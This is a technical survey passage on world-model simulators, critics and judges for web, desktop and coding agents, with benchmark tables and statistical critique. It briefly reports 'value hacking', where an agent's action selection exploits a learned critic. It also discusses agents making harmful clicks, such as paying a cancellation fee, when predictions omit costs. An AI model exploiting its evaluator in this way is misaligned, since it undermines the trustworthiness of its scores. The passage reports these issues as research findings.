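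The reactive score on Mind2Web-Live also differs between versions of the paper. The 2024 version used a score of 22.1 per cent from the benchmark's creators, equivalent to two more completed tasks than the score in the revised version. It also lists reactive agents built on GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4 Turbo, which all scored between 21.1 and 23.1 per cent. Gu and colleagues note that a benchmark doesn't distinguish well between models if such different ones get similar scores.

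Tree search completed 61 of the 233 VisualWebArena tasks (26.2 per cent), compared with 55 for WebDreamer and 41 for the reactive agent. Another table in the paper lists WebDreamer at 23.2 per cent, which is one task fewer. A six-task difference is too small to rank the two planning methods. The 2024 version of the paper reports almost the same rates, 17.7 per cent for the reactive agent, 23.6 for WebDreamer and 26.4 for tree search, but describes the benchmark as having 910 tasks. With that many tasks, the margin of error on WebDreamer's gain over the reactive agent would fall below four percentage points.

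The same version breaks the results down by difficulty:

| Difficulty | Reactive | WebDreamer | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 28.8% | 37.4% | 42.3% |
| Medium | 16.4% | 24.1% | 22.2% |
| Hard | 10.7% | 12.7% | 14.9% |

WebDreamer gained eight or nine points on easy and medium tasks but only two on hard ones. Gu and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to the fact that hard tasks require multi-step simulation, where predictions become less accurate. The tree-search figures come from Koh's paper, so small differences between the last two columns may also reflect different runs and hardware.

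### Time and real actions

The pattern on the classified-ads site held on the other two sites of VisualWebArena, with WebDreamer taking about a quarter of the time that tree search did:

| Site | Measure | Reactive | WebDreamer | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifieds | Actions | 3.4 | 4.1 | 9.9 |
| Classifieds | Seconds | 68 | 184 | 749 |
| Reddit | Actions | 5.1 | 5.2 | 13.6 |
| Reddit | Seconds | 84 | 234 | 972 |
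| Shopping | Actions | 4.5 | 4.5 | 11.4 |
| Shopping | Seconds | 88 | 179 | 786 |

Gu and colleagues call the overhead of simulation minimal. That is fair compared with tree search, but it understates the difference from the reactive agent. WebDreamer took two to nearly three times as long as that agent and cost about a dollar per task in 2024. They point out that running more of the simulations in parallel would make WebDreamer faster. Tree search is harder to speed up this way because each real action depends on the ones before it.

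WebDreamer explores by simulating actions, so it clicks about as often as a reactive agent, and its exploration leaves no abandoned orders or half-finished forms. It can still make a harmful click, because the judge scores a description of the simulated result, and that description may omit the harmful part.

### Simulation or re-ranking

Unlike a reactive agent, WebDreamer considers more than one action, filters the list, simulates the outcomes and has a judge compare them. Part of its gain could therefore come from having a choice of actions, and simulation may contribute little.

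Gu and colleagues tested the role of simulation by removing it and having the judge score each candidate directly on 100 shopping tasks from VisualWebArena. This re-ranking alone did slightly better than the reactive agent but much worse than the full system. They conclude that simulation plays a crucial role. Removing the filter also lowered the success rate, mainly because irrelevant candidates remained on pages where the right action was clear, and simulating them added noise.

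The ablation supports their conclusion, but 100 tasks is a small sample for comparing variants of one agent. At success rates near 25 per cent, the margin of error on the difference between two variants is about 12 points. The gain might also have come from the extra written reasoning, because removing the simulation removes both the prediction and a paragraph of reasoning about the action. Writing out the consequences before answering might have helped a 2024 model judge the action even if the prediction was partly wrong. A fairer control would give the judge the same amount of written reasoning without a prediction, or replace the prediction with the true next page. Nguyen and colleagues made the second comparison two years later, on desktop tasks.

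### Two and three steps ahead

Gu and colleagues tested whether simulating two or three steps ahead helps more than simulating one, using the same 100 shopping tasks and three ways to represent the predicted page. The world model wrote a description of the changes (as in the main system), the page's HTML code, or its accessibility tree, which is the structured list of elements that browsers provide for screen readers.

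All three beat the reactive agent, which does not plan, at horizons of 1 and 2, and they performed about equally well. At a horizon of 3, all three got worse. The description of changes declined most and fell below the reactive agent. The revised version of the paper repeats the horizon test on Online-Mind2Web.

Gu and colleagues attribute the decline to the imagined follow-up actions. The model that proposes them is given the goal, and it tends to propose helpful actions even when the predicted page doesn't offer them. In the shopping example, suppose the world model simulates a click on "Office Products" and predicts a page of paper and pens. The proposing model may then click a "Hard disks" link that isn't on that page. The world model then predicts a page of hard disks, and the poor first click looks promising. After two or three such steps, every candidate seems to lead to the goal,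 so the scores are nearly equal and the choice between candidates is close to random.

The description of changes fares worst in longer simulations because the model has to work out what the predicted page contains by applying one change after another to the original screenshot. HTML code or an accessibility tree lists the page's elements, so a proposer can at least check whether a link exists. For one or two steps, the description does equally well and takes less text, so Gu and colleagues kept it.

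The WebDreamer paper also cites this result to explain why it doesn't use MCTS. A more elaborate search would depend even more on predictions several steps ahead, which GPT-4o gets wrong.

### Dreamer-7B

Li and colleagues say in their survey that WebDreamer's trouble with longer horizons motivated smaller, specialised world models. For the revised paper, Gu and colleagues trained one, Dreamer-7B, on 3.1 million web interactions they had synthesised. It replaces GPT-4o in predicting what an action will do, and their published abstract describes its performance as comparable to GPT-4o's.

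A small model with public weights can run on the user's own hardware, where each prediction is cheap. Using one doesn't make the whole agent small, because WebDreamer also needs a proposer and a judge. In the released code, the judge makes ten ratings for every prediction at a horizon of 1.

"Comparable" also deserves some caution. On 233 tasks, two agents that both succeed about a quarter of the time can differ by more than seven points through chance alone, which is more than WebDreamer's gain over the reactive agent. A test like this can show that a small simulator doesn't badly hurt the agent's performance, but not that it predicts pages as well as GPT-4o does.

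### Later tests with stronger models

Newer models could make simulation more useful by predicting web pages more accurately, or less useful by judging actions well enough without it.

*MobileWorldBench* (2025) found that predicting the next screen helped on phone tasks. It compared M3A, an existing phone agent, with one version that scored actions directly and two that first used a world model to predict the next screen in words. The experiment used recent models, including Qwen3-VL-235B. Both versions with a world model outperformed plain M3A. The best result in the experiment came from the version that used the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B with extra training in prediction.

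Nguyen and colleagues found no such benefit on desktop tasks. They ran WebDreamer's released code on 360 tasks from OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of everyday work in programs such as LibreOffice, Chrome and the image editor GIMP. The open model Qwen3-VL-32B served as proposer, world model and judge. They mainly compared WebDreamer with an agent that used three candidates per step and a judge but no simulation. They also built an agent with perfect foresight, which copied the virtual machine, executed each candidate on its own copy and showed the judge the real screenshots.

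| What the judge sees | $H$ | Success within 15 steps | Success within 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No judge (reactive agent) | none | 42.5% | 44.9% |
| Candidates only | 0 | 43.8% | 47.4% |
| WebDreamer's predictions | 1 | 41.4% | 47.0% |
| WebDreamer's predictions | 2 | 40.1% | 47.5% |
| Real screenshots | 1 | 44.7% | 46.8% |
| Real screenshots | 2 | 48.0% | 50.6% |

Each figure is the average of three runs. WebDreamer's predictions did not improve on the judge alone at either step limit, and with 15 steps they made the agent slightly worse. A true picture of the next screen raised the score by 0.9 points with 15 steps and lowered it by 0.6 with 50, which amounts to no effect. So better predictions could not have made one-step simulation useful with this judge.

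Two steps of real screenshots improved results by three to four points. This fits Gu's diagnosis of the longer horizons. Looking two steps ahead helps when the predictions are accurate, but the benefit disappears with WebDreamer's predictions.

The experiment is close to a replication, but some differences could have disadvantaged WebDreamer. Nguyen and colleagues rewrote the prompts for desktops and left out the filter, which had helped in Gu's ablation. They also gave the agent without simulation a judge that ranks the candidates side by side, while WebDreamer's judge rates each one separately. R-WoM, another method they compared, simulates each candidate once and then ranks the simulations side by side. Without tutorials, it scored 44.2 per cent at $H=1$ and 44.9 at $H=2$ within 15 steps, both better than WebDreamer. Rating candidates separately may therefore explain part of WebDreamer's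 poor result.

Nguyen and colleagues also corrected a small fault that would have distorted the scores. WebDreamer's code cuts off each rating after 256 tokens (word fragments). Qwen's reasoning sometimes ran longer, so 10 to 16 per cent of its ratings were cut off before the verdict. The program counted these as 0, so an action could lose only because the reasoning about it was too long. They raised the limit to 1,024 tokens.

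Instructions helped much more than predictions. When the proposer and the judge both received a tutorial for the task, the agent without simulation completed 51.7 per cent of the tasks within 15 steps, up from 43.8 per cent. Adding real screenshots then brought no improvement, with scores between 49.4 and 51.6 per cent for horizons of 1 to 3. The pattern was similar with the stronger Qwen3.8-27B. Without tutorials, that model completed 65.7 per cent of the tasks within 50 steps as a reactive agent and 65.1 per cent when a judge chose among three candidates, so even re-ranking no longer helped.

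Foresight did help where the instructions were incomplete. One task in the planetarium program Celestia was to travel to Neptune within five steps. The tutorial listed three ways, which were pressing G, double-clicking and right-clicking, but it left out a click required before pressing G. The agent without simulation pressed G, stayed at Earth and ran out of steps. The agent with real screenshots tried all three on copies of the machine, saw that only the right-click worked and finished in four steps. A language model simulating the G shortcut could easily have made the same mistake as the tutorial and predicted a view of Neptune. In their version of R-WoM, Nguyen and colleagues told the world model to predict what a shortcut actually does in the program, "not the effect the candidate intends".

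Most failures with perfect foresight had a different cause. Nguyen and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash sort 2,116 of them by their main reason. The most common was that the agent could not tell whether the task was complete. The proposer and the judge both decided that an unfinished task was done, and the judge chose the action that ended the run. The second most common was a failure to recognise progress, in which the judge often repeated an action that had already failed. A language model assigned these labels, so the exact counts are uncertain, but individual cases are easy to follow. In one, the judge saw a real screenshot of the code editor VS Code with unwanted folders in its file list and mistook it for a success.

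## Training the simulator

WebDreamer originally used GPT-4o as its simulator, prompting it but not training it to predict how websites respond to actions. Other researchers have trained models specifically for this, and the predictions have become much more accurate. Task success has usually risen far less, partly because a simulator can predict most of a page correctly but miss the one detail needed to choose between two actions.

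### Can a language model foresee a click?

*Web Agents with World Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2024) begins by testing four language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 100 WebArena instructions that people had carried out by hand. Each model saw a page and the correct action, then chose which of two pages came next. The wrong option was a similarly worded page from the same session. The models chose correctly 54.75 per cent of the time on average, little better than chance, and people did far better.

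In another test, the models had to find the correct action among ten candidates. On average, they chose correctly 49 per cent of the time when they saw only the current page. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 53 to 73 per cent when it also saw the page each action led to. Those were real pages, so even with a perfect simulator GPT-4o would have picked a wrong action more than a quarter of the time.

Chae and colleagues conclude that these models lacked a world model and would benefit from one. The ten-candidate test clearly shows the benefit, but the two-page test is stricter than planning requires. Telling apart two similar pages from one session is harder than predicting that "Electronics" leads to computer parts, and that prediction was enough for WebDreamer in its shopping example.

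### Predicting changes instead of pages

Chae's team then trained a simulator for their own agent, WMA (world-model-augmented). They used a language model to generate 870 instructions for the WebArena sites, had GPT-4o-mini attempt each one five times, and collected about 14,000 steps from these attempts.

WMA's simulator, like WebDreamer's, describes only the changes to a page. Writing out a full WebArena page would take about 4,000 tokens even as an accessibility tree, most of them copied from the previous page. To prepare the training data, the team used a matching algorithm to pair page elements before and after each action, then listed those the action had added, deleted or updated. A language model turned each list into a short description. The team then trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to write that description from the instruction, the current page and the action.

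Li and colleagues call this delta prediction and argue that the choice between it and full-state prediction depends on the size of the observation. Full states suit text games and program output, where each observation is short and the next step needs all of it. In ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, fine-tuned models predict the full next state with about 99 per cent accuracy. Deltas suit web pages, at least for scoring candidates one step ahead. DynaWeb predicts the change and applies it to the old accessibility tree, which produces a complete page from which to simulate the next step. This might avoid WebDreamer's difficulty with longer simulations.

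Chae and colleagues compared the options on 200 WebArena tasks, with GPT-4o-mini as the proposer:

| What the critic sees besides the current page and the action | Tasks completed | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36 | 18.0% |
| A prediction from untrained GPT-4o-mini | 35 | 17.5% |
| The full next page, predicted by a trained Llama | 29 | 14.5% |
| The changes, predicted by a trained Llama | 44 | 22.0% |

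The untrained simulator didn't help the agent, much as WebDreamer's predictions didn't help in Nguyen's desktop tests. The agent did worse with a simulator trained on full pages than with no simulator. The margin of error for the difference between two rows is seven or eight points, so only the gap between training on full pages and training on changes is near the usual threshold for significance. The four-point gain over scoring without a prediction could be chance.

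### What WMA gained

The complete agent works much like WebDreamer with $H=1$, but a critic scores the predictions instead of a judge. Chae and colleagues trained the critic, another Llama-3.1-8B, on Mind2Web, a collection of recorded human sessions on 137 websites. They labelled each action with its position as a fraction of the session's length, so the second of five actions got 0.4. The critic therefore estimates progress through a task, not the probability of success. The critic did only slightly better than an untrained judge. With GPT-4o-mini as the proposer, the agent completed 13.5 per cent of WebArena tasks with the critic and 12.7 per cent with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, a difference of six or seven tasks out of 812.

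With GPT-4o, WMA completed 16.6 per cent of WebArena tasks, compared with 12.8 per cent for a reactive agent. With GPT-4o-mini, it completed 13.5 per cent, compared with 9.4. These 2024 scores are low by current standards, but both gains exceed their sampling margins of a little over three points. WebDreamer's gains on individual test sets did not exceed theirs. Part of each WMA gain comes from having several candidates to choose from. WMA took 140 seconds per task, compared with 748 for Koh's tree search, and its model fees were about a seventh as high. Some of that saving is unrelated to simulation, because tree search also incurred fees for processing screenshots.

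The benefit varied widely between sites. With GPT-4o-mini, success rose from 11.6 to 22.3 per cent on the map site, but only from 18.8 to 19.3 per cent on the shopping site. Chae and colleagues suggest that a shop can return too many different product lists for the simulator to learn them. Of the 50 wrong predictions they examined, 42 per cent contained things that could not have appeared, such as products the shop didn't sell. Another 26 per cent were wrong about how a page element works. For example, the simulator predicted that a search would succeed when the agent had typed a new term without deleting the old one. A further 24 per cent were true but too vague to be useful. The simulator also receives the user's instruction as input, which may bias it towards predicting the product the user wants.

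Mind2Web tests agents on recorded tasks, in which an agent has to choose the same action as the human at every step. The team added WMA to Agent Workflow Memory, an agent that reuses routines from earlier tasks, with GPT-3.5 as the proposer. The share of tasks with every step correct rose from 15.3 to 25.4 per cent on new tasks from familiar websites, but only from 6.2 to 8.5 per cent on unfamiliar websites and from 9.5 to 10.1 per cent in unfamiliar subject areas. Some of what the simulator learned was probably specific to the sites in its training data.

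Chae and colleagues also tried showing the proposer the predicted result of its first action and letting it revise that action. On the map site, this raised success from 11.6 to 13.4 per cent, whereas the agent reached 22.3 per cent by choosing among several simulated candidates.

### Rewarding correct predictions

A free-text description is difficult for a program to check, so Chae's simulator learned only to imitate example descriptions. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *RLVR-World*, had their simulator list the exact changes instead, which allowed them to train it by reinforcement learning on a score that a program can compute. They started with a version of Qwen with only 1.5 billion parameters and fine-tuned it on data from the WMA project. The model then wrote several predictions for each page and action, and each prediction earned the reward

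$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Precision, $P$, is the share of predicted changes that happened. Recall, $R$, is the share of real changes that the model predicted. Invented products lower precision and omissions lower recall. A predicted change counts only if it exactly matches a real one, so a vague prediction gets no credit. The training algorithm compares each prediction's reward with the average for its group and makes above-average predictions more likely.

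The team tested the simulator in the same MPC loop as WMA, with the larger model DeepSeek-V3 as both proposer and judge:

| Simulator | Precision | $F_1$ | Agent's success on WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.6% | 11.8% | not reported |
| After fine-tuning | 49.0% | 49.9% | 12.1% |
| After reinforcement learning | 72.8% | 65.1% | 14.3% |

Reinforcement learning raised $F_1$ by 15 points and task success by 2.2 points. The gain in success is about 18 of WebArena's 812 tasks and is smaller than the 3.3-point margin of error, so it could be due to chance. Wu and colleagues compared the two trained simulators only with each other, not with DeepSeek-V3 acting alone, so the result doesn't show that either simulator helped the agent. They expect larger gains from a stronger proposer and judge, and from training on longer pages, which they left out to save memory.

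On 2,954 test moves in text games, their best simulator predicted 63.2 per cent of the next states correctly, almost matching GPT-4's 64.8 per cent. On moves that changed the state of the game, however, it was right only 33.8 per cent of the time, compared with 51.6 per cent for GPT-4. Its overall accuracy was close to GPT-4's because it was better at recognising moves that change nothing. That skill helps a planner avoid wasted moves, but not choose between two moves that both have an effect.

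### Objective mismatch

A more accurate simulator can still lead to a worse choice. In the hotel example, free cancellation has ended and pressing the cancel button costs 40 euros. Suppose the agent has three candidate actions, and each would change ten details on the page. Simulator A predicts nearly all the details correctly, while simulator B gets many headings and button labels wrong.

| Candidate | Real outcome | A's prediction | Score with A | B's prediction | Score with B |
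|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press "Cancel booking" | Cancelled for 40 euros | 9 of 10 right, fee missing | 0.9 | 6 of 10 right, fee included | 0.3 |
| Ask for a waiver | Request for free cancellation sent | 10 of 10 right | 0.8 | 6 of 10 right | 0.7 |
| Change the dates | Booking moved to April | 10 of 10 right | 0.1 | 6 of 10 right | 0.1 |

Simulator A gets 29 of 30 details right, and simulator B gets 18. The agent presses the cancel button when it uses A, and the user pays 40 euros, but it asks for a waiver when it uses B. B's errors are harmless because they don't change the order of the candidates, while A's single error puts the wrong candidate first. An $F_1$ reward would still give A the higher score, because the fee counts as only one change among ten.

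Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, named this problem in work on simulated control tasks. Researchers usually fit a simulator's parameters $\theta$ to make the recorded transitions as probable as possible, then use the simulator to find the actions that earn the most reward $r$:

$$\text{Training: }\ \arg\max_\theta\sum_i\log p_\theta(s'_i\mid s_i,a_i)$$

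$$\text{Planning: }\ \arg\max_{a_t,\dots,a_{t+H-1}}\mathbb{E}\sum_{i=t}^{t+H-1}r(s_i,a_i)$$

Here $s'_i$ is the state that followed action $a_i$ in state $s_i$. The reward appears only in the planning objective, so training doesn't penalise errors more heavily when they lead the planner to choose a worse action.

Lambert and colleagues trained 1,000 simulators for cartpole, the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, and 2,400 for a simulated running robot. The planner tended to earn more reward with simulators that were more accurate on data from expert runs, but reward had no clear relationship with accuracy across the full range of possible states. They also altered the last layer of one cartpole simulator, about 1 per cent of its parameters, to make the planner fail. The planner's reward fell from 176 to 98, while the simulator's accuracy on its validation data improved slightly. This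 is a worst case, because ordinary training doesn't search for such harmful changes, but it shows that accuracy doesn't guarantee good planning.

Their remedy was to give more weight in training to transitions near the path of a successful run. This helped the planner learn cartpole from less data, but it requires a successful run first. *Mismatched No More* (2021) instead trains the simulator and the agent's policy on one shared objective. A classifier learns to tell real transitions from simulated ones, the simulator learns to produce realistic transitions, and the policy learns to avoid states where the simulation looks unrealistic. Wei, Lambert and colleagues survey such remedies in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023). For a web simulator, the simplest equivalent would be to give the fee more weight than the page heading, but the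 designer would need to know in advance which details matter to the user.

### More accurate predictions, similar success

*Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents WorldEvolver, a system that improves a simulator's predictions without changing the underlying model. It records what each action did. Before a new prediction, it retrieves the five past transitions with the most similar actions and adds them to the prompt. It also turns wrong predictions into written rules. With the open model Gemma-4-26B, the share of predictions that exactly matched the environment's real text rose from 3.6 to 52.9 per cent in ALFWorld and from 0.4 to 51.6 per cent in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of science experiments.

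To find out how much remembering earlier tasks helped the system, the team repeated the tests while regularly clearing the memory. They used both ReAct agents, which reason in writing before each action, and ReflAct agents, which also compare their situation with the goal.

| Environment | Memory | Exact predictions | Success, ReAct | Success, ReflAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Kept | 52.9% | 24.6% | 24.6% |
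| ALFWorld | Cleared | 43.9% | 24.1% | 23.9% |
| ScienceWorld | Kept | 51.6% | 46.7% | 48.9% |
| ScienceWorld | Cleared | 20.7% | 45.6% | 47.8% |

In ScienceWorld, clearing the memory cut prediction accuracy by more than half, while task success fell by only 1.1 points. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the contrast, because the researchers cleared the memory before every run in the prediction test but let agents keep it between attempts in the success test. Each agent also had five attempts at a task and passed if any of them succeeded. Zhang and colleagues also point out that a wrong prediction lowers success only if it leads to a harmful action that the agent can't correct once it sees the real result.

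WorldEvolver's design may also limit the benefit. The agent drafts one action, reads the simulator's prediction and may then revise the action, which is the approach that worked poorly for Chae on the map site. The agent never uses the simulator to rank candidates.

Two older methods in the same experiments illustrate objective mismatch more directly. In ALFWorld with Gemma, RAWM-φ, which retrieves examples from a fixed collection, predicted 20.1 per cent of observations exactly, compared with 1.5 per cent for ITP-I, which varies how many steps it imagines. But the ReAct agent completed only 30 of 134 tasks with RAWM-φ, compared with 34 with ITP-I. In ScienceWorld, it completed 39 of 90 tasks with RAWM-φ and 31 with ITP-I. An agent with no world model completed 32 tasks in ALFWorld and 40 in ScienceWorld, slightly more than the agent using RAWM-φ, the more accurate simulator, completed in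 either environment.

WorldEvolver can withhold doubtful predictions from the agent. It measures its confidence in a prediction by the average probability the model gave to each token, and shows the agent only predictions above a threshold. This helped the ReAct agent on Gemma, which completed 35 tasks in ALFWorld and 47 in ScienceWorld, more than with no world model. With the stronger GPT-5.4-mini, the filtered system beat the agent without a world model in two of four comparisons and lost in the other two, and the confidence intervals overlapped in all four. Zhang and colleagues think the stronger model could already anticipate most outcomes by itself.

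### Seer and small research agents

The largest recent gains come from agents that answer questions by searching the web and reading pages. *Seer* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulator on 700,000 pairs of tool calls and responses. Given a search query, the simulator writes a plausible list of results. Given a web address and a goal, it writes the passage that the page-reading tool would extract. It doesn't see the user's question, so it can tailor a search result to the answer the user wants only if the wording of the call hints at that answer.

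A separate critic was trained on about a million partial histories. A partial history from a run that ended in a wrong answer is labeled 0. One from a run that ended in a correct answer is labeled $0.95^n$, where $n$ is the number of steps remaining, so the label four steps before a correct answer is 0.81. The agent proposes the candidate actions, and only the chosen one goes to the real tools. Only real responses enter the agent's history as evidence.

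On GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require research and tool use, Seer with 32 candidates per step raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-4B from 13.6 to 41.7 per cent and that of Qwen3.5-9B from 22.3 to 50.5 per cent. The 4B agent with Seer did much better than the 9B agent alone. On another benchmark, BrowseComp, the team found that agents made about as many real tool calls with Seer as without it. Seer does add considerable local computation, because the simulator and the critic are both built on a 9-billion-parameter model, more than twice the size of the smaller agent.

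A comparison with four candidates per step separates the contributions of the simulator and the critic. All the agents here are versions of Qwen3.5, and the figures are accuracy on GAIA:

| How the agent chooses | 4B | 9B | 35B | 397B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No choice (reactive agent) | 13.6% | 22.3% | 57.3% | 68.9% |
| Judge with real responses | 16.5% | 44.7% | 62.1% | 73.8% |
| Critic with no responses | 23.3% | 31.1% | 61.2% | 72.8% |
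| Critic with simulated responses | 29.1% | 35.9% | 62.1% | 76.7% |
| Critic with real responses | 38.8% | 45.6% | 66.0% | 71.8% |

For the 4B agent, the critic matters most. Even with real responses, the judge barely improved on the reactive agent, while the critic did better without any. The 9B agent's judge, by contrast, made good use of real responses. Hao's RAP, which uses a single model to propose, simulate and judge, helped neither agent. Its average accuracy across five benchmarks was 8.0 per cent for the 4B agent and 13.9 for the 9B, compared with 8.3 and 14.2 for the reactive agents.

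Zhou and colleagues tested eight agents and found that giving the critic simulated tool responses improved results by an average of 2.8 points over the critic alone, with seven gains and one tie. Using real responses instead added another 3.3 points on average. The critic learned from histories that included tool responses, so it may have been at a disadvantage without them, and the true benefit of simulation could be smaller.

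Some of the simulator's success probably comes from memorized training data. When asked for the NASA award number in an astronomy paper, it produced the exact number, 80GSFC21M0002. This number can't be inferred from how web pages behave, so it must have been in the training data. A simulator that depends on recall may do worse on pages published after it was trained.

The team also tested how well the critic ranks candidates. GPT-5.5, given the correct answer, chose the best action at each step, and the team counted how often the critic chose the same one. For the 397B agent on GAIA, the two agreed 25 per cent of the time with four candidates, the same as random choice, and 10 per cent of the time with 32. Several actions can be equally good, so a disagreement isn't always a mistake. More candidates also give the agent more chances to pick one the critic has overrated, and the 35B agent's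 accuracy on GAIA fell from 64.1 per cent with eight candidates to 57.3 per cent with 32.

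## Coding agents with critics and judges

Seer's critic improved all four research agents on GAIA even when it saw no tool responses. Several coding agents also rely entirely on choosing an action without first running the candidates. The proposer samples a few shell commands or edits, a selector picks one based on the text of the candidates and the history so far, and only that one runs. In the general scoring formula, $H$ is zero. The main designs differ in their selector, which can be a critic trained on past attempts, an off-the-shelf judge, or a small critic that first decides whether a choice is worth making.

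### A critic trained on past attempts

Zainullina and colleagues use a critic because nobody can reliably save and restore their agent's Docker container. For example, background processes can get new IDs when restored, so a test server the agent launched ten steps earlier might stop responding.

To train the critic, the team collected 6,500 software issues with known fixes from 2,500 Python repositories and filtered out the benchmark's test problems. The open model Qwen2.5-72B attempted every issue, and each attempt scored 1 if it solved the issue and 0 if not. The team fine-tuned the model on a selection of the successful attempts, had the new version attempt the issues again, and repeated the process. They trained the critic, starting from Llama-3.1-70B, on the successful and failed attempts of every version. An action's value depends on which agent continues the task, so the critic's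 prompt names the version that made the attempt.

Each attempt has only one reward, at the end, and this makes it hard to label the actions before it. The simplest method gives every action the final result. If an agent repairs the right function and then breaks something else in its last edit, the good repair also gets a 0. Zainullina's team used temporal-difference learning, which mixes the final result with the critic's own estimates. In its standard form, the label for step $t$ is

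$$G_t=r_t+\gamma\left[(1-\lambda)\,\hat Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})+\lambda\,G_{t+1}\right].$$

With $\lambda=1$, the label depends only on the final result, and with $\lambda=0$ it depends only on the critic's estimate for the next action. Suppose an attempt fails after a good repair, the critic valued the action following the repair at 0.8, and $\gamma=1$. If the label for that next action is 0, the repair gets $0.3\times0.8=0.24$ with $\lambda=0.7$, instead of the 0 it would get with $\lambda=1$. The critic's estimates can be wrong, so using them adds some bias but reduces noise. Setting $\lambda$ to 0.7 led to more solved problems than setting it to 0 or 1.

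The agent also succeeded more often as the discount factor $\gamma$ approached 1, though its runs became longer. With a lower $\gamma$, the critic undervalues steps that delay the end of the task, such as reproducing the bug or running the tests, so the agent tends to skip them.

The critic raised the Qwen agent's success rate on the 50-problem sample from 22.8 to 32.4 per cent when runs that ended without a submitted fix could restart up to ten times. Without restarts, the critic raised it from 16.2 to 26.8 per cent. Restarting alone therefore raised the success rate of the reactive agent, which has no critic, by 6.6 points.

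On the full SWE-bench Verified benchmark of 500 problems, the team sampled eight candidates per step and then chose among 15 complete attempts. The agent solved 40.8 per cent, the best result at the time for a system built on open models. The previous best in their comparison, SWE-Gym, solved 32 per cent by choosing among 32 attempts.

Sampling more than about eight candidates per step brought no further benefit. Using the critic to select actions also raised its average score for attempts that later failed. The researchers call this value hacking, and it is a form of model exploitation. They suggest retraining the critic on the failures that result from its own choices.

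### A judge at every turn

Training such a critic takes tens of thousands of attempts. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an off-the-shelf judge could do the same job. The experiments used the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, in which an agent works at a command line on jobs such as configuring a web server, writing an interpreter or repairing a compiler. The proposer was either Qwen3.6-35B or the larger K2-Horizon-375B, and the judge was either Kimi-K3 or DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. At every turn, the judge read the task, the full history and the candidate commands, but not the proposer's reasoning. It then returned the number of the candidate it judged best, with a short rationale.

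Each success rate below is an average over four attempts per task and combines the results from both judges. The table lists both costs where they differed between judges.

| Proposer | Candidates per turn | Success | Turns per attempt | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon | 1 | 73.3% | 69.5 | 1× |
| K2-Horizon | 4 | 77.9% | 41 | 3.6× to 3.9× |
| K2-Horizon | 8 | 76.7% | 34 to 37 | 5.6× to 6.3× |
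| Qwen3.6 | 1 | 47.5% | 64.9 | 1× |
| Qwen3.6 | 4 | 52.8% | 40 | 5.2× to 5.7× |
| Qwen3.6 | 8 | 55.2% | 34 | 8.2× to 8.7× |

If every attempt is treated as independent, the margin of error is about 5.5 points for K2-Horizon's gains and a little over 6 points for Qwen's. Only Qwen's gain with eight candidates exceeds its margin. The real margins may be smaller because all the agents attempted the same tasks. Going from four candidates to eight helped Qwen only with Kimi as the judge, when passing attempts rose from 189 to 207 out of 356. With DeepSeek as the judge, passing attempts went from 187 to 186.

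Runs became 40 to 50 per cent shorter but used several times as many output tokens. These counts exclude input tokens, even though the judge reads the entire history at every turn. Bhandari and colleagues describe their experiment as closer to a thought experiment than a practical method.

### Why better single choices improve a whole run

The theory behind both designs is one-step policy improvement. If an agent knows $Q^\pi$, picks the action with the highest value once and then returns to its usual policy $\pi$, it does at least as well on average as with $\pi$ alone. Picking the highest-valued action again at the next step cannot lower the average result, so doing this at every step gives a policy at least as good as $\pi$ from every state.

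A judge falls short of this ideal because it sees only a few sampled actions and may pick the wrong one. Bhandari and colleagues therefore prove a weaker condition. It uses the advantage of an action, which measures how much better the action is than the policy's average choice:

$$A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s).$$

Let $\pi_N$ be the policy of an agent that samples $N$ candidates from $\pi$ and runs the one the judge picks. This agent does at least as well as the reactive agent if

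$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_N},\,a\sim\pi_N}\left[A^\pi(s,a)\right]\ge 0.$$

Here $d^{\pi_N}$ is the distribution of states that the new policy visits, with later states discounted by $\gamma$. The judge can therefore make bad choices in some states if good choices elsewhere outweigh them, and its errors in states that the new policy never reaches don't matter.

The proof splits the average advantage in a state into two parts. One is $g$, the gain that a perfect selector would get from the sampled candidates, and the other is $\epsilon$, the loss from the judge's mistakes. The change in expected reward, $J$, is

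$$J(\pi_N)-J(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_N}}\left[g(s)-\epsilon(s)\right].$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a command has just failed, and that the proposer would run it again 60 per cent of the time and read the error log 40 per cent of the time. It goes on to solve the task in 40 per cent of cases after rerunning the command and 70 per cent after reading the log. The state's value is then 0.52, and the two actions' advantages are −0.12 and +0.18. Four samples include reading the log at least once in 87 per cent of cases, so a perfect selector would raise the expected success to 0.661, a gain of 0.141. A judge that picks the wrong action in 30 per cent of the lists that contain both loses 0.076 of that gain, leaving 0.065. The judge could be wrong in about 56 per cent of those lists before the agent did worse than with no judge, because the proposer chooses the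 worse action more often than the better one.

In the equation, the change in reward is proportional to the average advantage, so the condition that the average advantage be non-negative only restates that the new policy is at least as good as the old one. Checking the condition in advance requires knowing $Q^\pi$, which Bhandari's team did not measure. $Q^\pi$ also assumes that the proposer continues the task, so even a strong judge can go wrong by choosing a clever first step that the proposer cannot follow up.

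### What the judges preferred

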